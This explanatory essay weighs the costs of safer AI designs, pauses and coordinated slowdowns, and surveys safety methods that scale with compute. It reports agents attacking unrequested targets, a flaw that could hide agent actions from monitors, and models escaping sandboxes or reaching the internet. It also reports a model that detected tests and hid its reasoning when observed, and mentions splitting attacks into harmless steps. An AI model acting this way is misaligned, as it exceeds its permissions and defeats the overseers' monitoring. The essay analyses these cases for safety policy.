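If 1% of the work costs 100 times as much, the total cost nearly doubles. If only 0.1% does, the total rises by about 10%, which Leike thinks might already be too much in a competitive market. If the work costs 1,000 times as much, the total rises to about 11 times the original when 1% of the work is affected, and about doubles when 0.1% is.

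These figures leave out training, which also costs more for a sparse transformer. The developer pays that extra cost in full, however rarely it uses the model. If the ordinary model costs $1 billion to train, an equally capable sparse one costs at least $100 billion. For $1 billion, the developer gets a sparse model that is at least 20 months behind. Selective use is therefore affordable mainly when a weaker model can handle the dangerous work.

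Developers can let an agent do routine work freely but require it to ask permission before it opens an internet connection, copies a model's weights or switches off a monitor. Judging such a request is often easier than doing the work behind it, so a less capable checker can sometimes be enough. But some work is dangerous partly because it is difficult. If a very capable model proposes a change to its successor's training, a checker that is 20 months behind may not notice that the change would also make the successor better at hiding things.

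The developer also has to recognise dangerous tasks before assigning them to a model. Suppose 100 tasks in every 10,000 are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It sends 95 dangerous tasks and 495 harmless ones to the expensive design, and leaves five dangerous tasks with the ordinary model. The expensive design then handles 5.9% of the work. If it costs 100 times as much per task, the total cost rises almost sevenfold, whereas with a perfect filter it would roughly double.

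Sorting tasks by what people asked for may not be enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets, including the company Hugging Face, that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. To prevent this, a developer would have to check each risky action, whatever the assignment was.

Agents might get around those checks too. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups haven't verified the fixes. An agent could also split an attack into steps that each look harmless.

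As AI takes over AI research, a company will find it harder to keep costs down by using the safer design only for selected work. A hidden flaw could do the most damage in AI research, because one model can pass it on to the next. 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, cites OpenAI's statement that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If AI research made up a fifth of a company's AI work, doing all of it with a design that costs 100 times as much would multiply the total cost of the company's AI work by almost 21. The company would have to limit the safer design to a much smaller set of tasks, such as choosing what the next model learns from and deciding whether it has passed its safety tests.

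### Spending a lead

A company that is ahead can lose some time and stay ahead. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June. He thought this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a company with a four-month lead could use a design that needs about 2.5 times as much compute without falling behind. Delaying a release is not equivalent to using such a design, since a company can keep a model from the public and still use it to build the next one.

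A company that switches to a safer design with a constant extra cost loses some of its lead only once, because it then improves at the same rate as its rivals. If it pauses development instead, it loses more of its lead with every pause.

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company halted frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI's biggest training run stopped for a few weeks while the company tightened security and ran more tests on Astra. OpenAI later released Astra even though the testers could not establish that it was safe.

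In September, another OpenAI model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the resulting pause at 11 days. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. So the pause produced specific repairs, although OpenAI says it came at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

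On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues, and that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

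The delay is hard to check. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. In an October filing for its stock market listing, the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and it released new models in September and November. The blog's author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

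| Step | What it held back | Length | Growth in effective compute over that time, at 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Its largest training run | A few weeks | About 1.2-fold in three weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models | 11 days | 1.09-fold |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | 1.4-fold |
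| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve its successors | 14 days per model | 1.1-fold |

None of these steps would have offset more than a small safety tax. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is almost speechless at how short the 14-day wait is. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly, in which case the waits would add only 12 weeks in total.

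Evidence also suggests that Anthropic had been speeding up before it announced these steps. METR studied the company's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This is less reassuring than Anthropic's own earlier finding of no sustained twofold acceleration. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

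METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration and guessed that AI's help with research was responsible. If that guess is right, delaying a large pretraining run may not affect the main source of the acceleration. The waiting period targets that source more directly, but it is very short.

A company that pauses alone will probably also fall further behind in the future than it would today. 80,000 Hours estimates that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but could fall several months behind a rival that used AI for all its research. In six weeks, rivals' effective compute grows 1.4-fold at today's rate, and would grow 2.2-fold if the rate reached 1,000-fold a year.

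### Slowing everyone at once

If all the leading developers slow down together, none has to give up its lead. In an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies called on governments to arrange this. Fist and colleagues examine the letter's claims and suggest that governments first define when automated AI research becomes likely to pose severe risks. Once companies cross that threshold, governments would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks.

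Amodei's September proposal has three steps. Outside evaluators would get access to each company similar to employees' access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which lets outsiders verify a slowdown but doesn't cause one. Parts of the second step need government support because competitors face legal difficulties in agreeing to slow down.

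Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation to include a longer version of Anthropic's waiting period, around 60 to 90 days, for all frontier developers. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Its proposal would require developers to have safeguards in place before their systems crossed each new threshold.

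By comparison, the White House accord of 29 September 2026 slows nothing. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes commitments by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties or supervising agency. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* objects that every signatory already operates such controls. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies did agree in December to hire the auditors by the end of 2026 and set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027.

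Even an enforced slowdown would help some designs much more than others. If it cut the growth of effective compute from 15-fold to fourfold a year, a structured design with 100-fold headroom would lead for 3.3 years instead of 20 months. But a safer design that always needed 100 times as much compute as its rivals would remain just as far behind them in capability.

A cap on capability would help the costly design more, because the design could catch up while its rivals stayed at the cap. If developers had to hold their most capable models at a fixed level for 20 months, but could still use more compute and better algorithms to bring safer designs up to that level, a design that cost 100 times as much as its rivals would catch up. A 90-day hold would be long enough only for a design that cost about twice as much.

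Checkpoints could give inspectable designs an advantage. 80,000 Hours describes a system in which a company whose model reaches a dangerous level of capability has to show that it can control the model before making it more powerful. If this took six months for an opaque model and one month for an inspectable one, the five months saved would make up for needing about three times as much compute.

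That advantage exists only if the people running the checkpoint ask for evidence that is easier to get from an inspectable design. Ordinary safety tests are already unreliable. About half the time, Astra detected that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. If regulators accept good behaviour in such tests as proof of safety, the opaque model may pass just as quickly.

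Companies could also evade or ignore the rules. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies could easily game risk reports, and says that evaluators haven't received the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The 2025 revision of OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A slowdown that leaves out one capable developer could therefore collapse quickly.

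### Letting AI build the structure

Engineered structure has always taken a lot of labor because people have to make it by hand. Researchers spent about 20 person-years proving that seL4 meets its specification. It is an operating system kernel (the core that controls what other programs can do) with roughly 9,000 lines of code. At that rate, a million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer might be able to run millions of AI researchers, which could do that much work in under a day. The real speedup would be smaller, because the parts of a large program interact and the proofs can't be divided so neatly.

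Work of this kind suits AI because software can check the result, as it did with AlphaProof's proofs. In October 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight computational tasks, according to Business Standard. The model proposed a circuit, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again, without human input between rounds. Some of its circuits were at least ten times better than published ones. These circuits are engineered designs produced by a general method, and a proof checker could serve as the evaluator for verified software.

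ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has relied on this division of labour since it dropped its plans for specialised machine learning. So better general models undermined the specialised approach but made the division of labour easier to implement.

Verified software could make a general model safer to use even if nobody understands how the model works. A sandbox or permission system that was proven correct would limit what agents could reach, regardless of their reasoning. But OpenAI's model got out in September through a configuration error, and proving a program correct doesn't help if someone configures it wrongly. Engineers would have to include the configuration in the proof.

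They would also have to get the verified version into use, which can take months even if AI writes it in minutes. During its defence tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a common data compression tool, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version at the time.

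AI labour might also speed up the work of understanding models. Gao and colleagues took about a day to explain each of three circuits in their sparse transformers. At that speed, one person would need over 2,700 years to explain a million circuits, but a million AI researchers could do it in a day. People can test whether an explanation predicts something new, as Gao and colleagues did with the bracket circuit, though no test of an explanation is as conclusive as checking a proof with a proof checker.

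The hard part is deciding what to prove or explain. METR found the clearest acceleration on tasks that software or a language model can grade, but nobody can reliably grade whether a specification covers everything that people care about. If AI writes the specification, the program and the proof, a mistake or a deliberate gap in the specification will pass every later check. People could read the specification, but a full account of how a power grid should behave may be as hard to follow as the software that runs it. AI labour therefore makes proofs easy to produce before it makes them trustworthy, and progress is limited by how quickly people can check specifications.

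### Safety methods that improve with compute

In *The Sweet Lesson*, the researcher Jesse Hoogland draws a different conclusion from Sutton's history. If the winning methods are those that make the best use of growing compute, solutions to AI safety should also improve as compute grows. Such a method wouldn't need a temporary advantage, because the same growth in compute that makes hand-built designs uncompetitive would improve it.

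His examples include ordinary reasoning models. In deliberative alignment, a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, so more time to think can make it safer. In AI control, one team attacks a set of safeguards while another defends them, and a longer contest gives a more reliable estimate of the chance that a model could do something like smuggle out its own weights. Bengio's Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an action causes a catastrophe, and its estimates should become more accurate with more compute. Some interpretability methods would explain the most important parts of a model first, then use more compute to explain the rest.

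However, the methods have to improve faster than the danger grows. In an invented example, a monitor's miss rate halves with each tenfold increase in its compute. If more capable models attempt twice as many dangerous actions over the same tenfold growth, the number missed stays the same. If they attempt three times as many, the number missed rises by half, even though the monitor has improved. The developer would then have to devote a growing share of its compute to monitoring, and the safety tax would rise.

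Hoogland acknowledges that the methods must also become safe in the limit. A debate between two AI systems might converge on the truth, or on arguments too tangled for anyone to find the flaw. He wants theorists to work out where each method leads with unlimited compute and experimenters to check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice. A comment on his essay gives an example of what can go wrong. When developers train a model against a reward model, a network that predicts what people would approve of, the predicted approval keeps rising but the real quality eventually falls. Larger reward models reduce the problem, but there may be no size at which it disappears.

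More compute could also weaken a safety method. If more capable models write down less of their reasoning, a monitor that reads it will have less to check. A method that improved across the models researchers have tested could still get worse with the next one.

Hoogland's approach gives up part of the original reason for engineered structure, which was that people could inspect the designed parts and vouch for a system before using it. Debate and control leave the model's reasoning to learning and search, and provide evidence that the model behaves well rather than a design people can follow. That is a considerable loss for someone who wanted structure in order to understand AI, unless the interpretability methods on Hoogland's list succeed, but it might be a very small one for someone who only wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

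In either case, people would still write the rules of a debate, decide which actions a control system blocks, and build the checker that accepts or rejects a proof. These parts can stay small as the models grow and don't have to match the models' abilities, but they have to be right before the models become capable enough to exploit a mistake in them.
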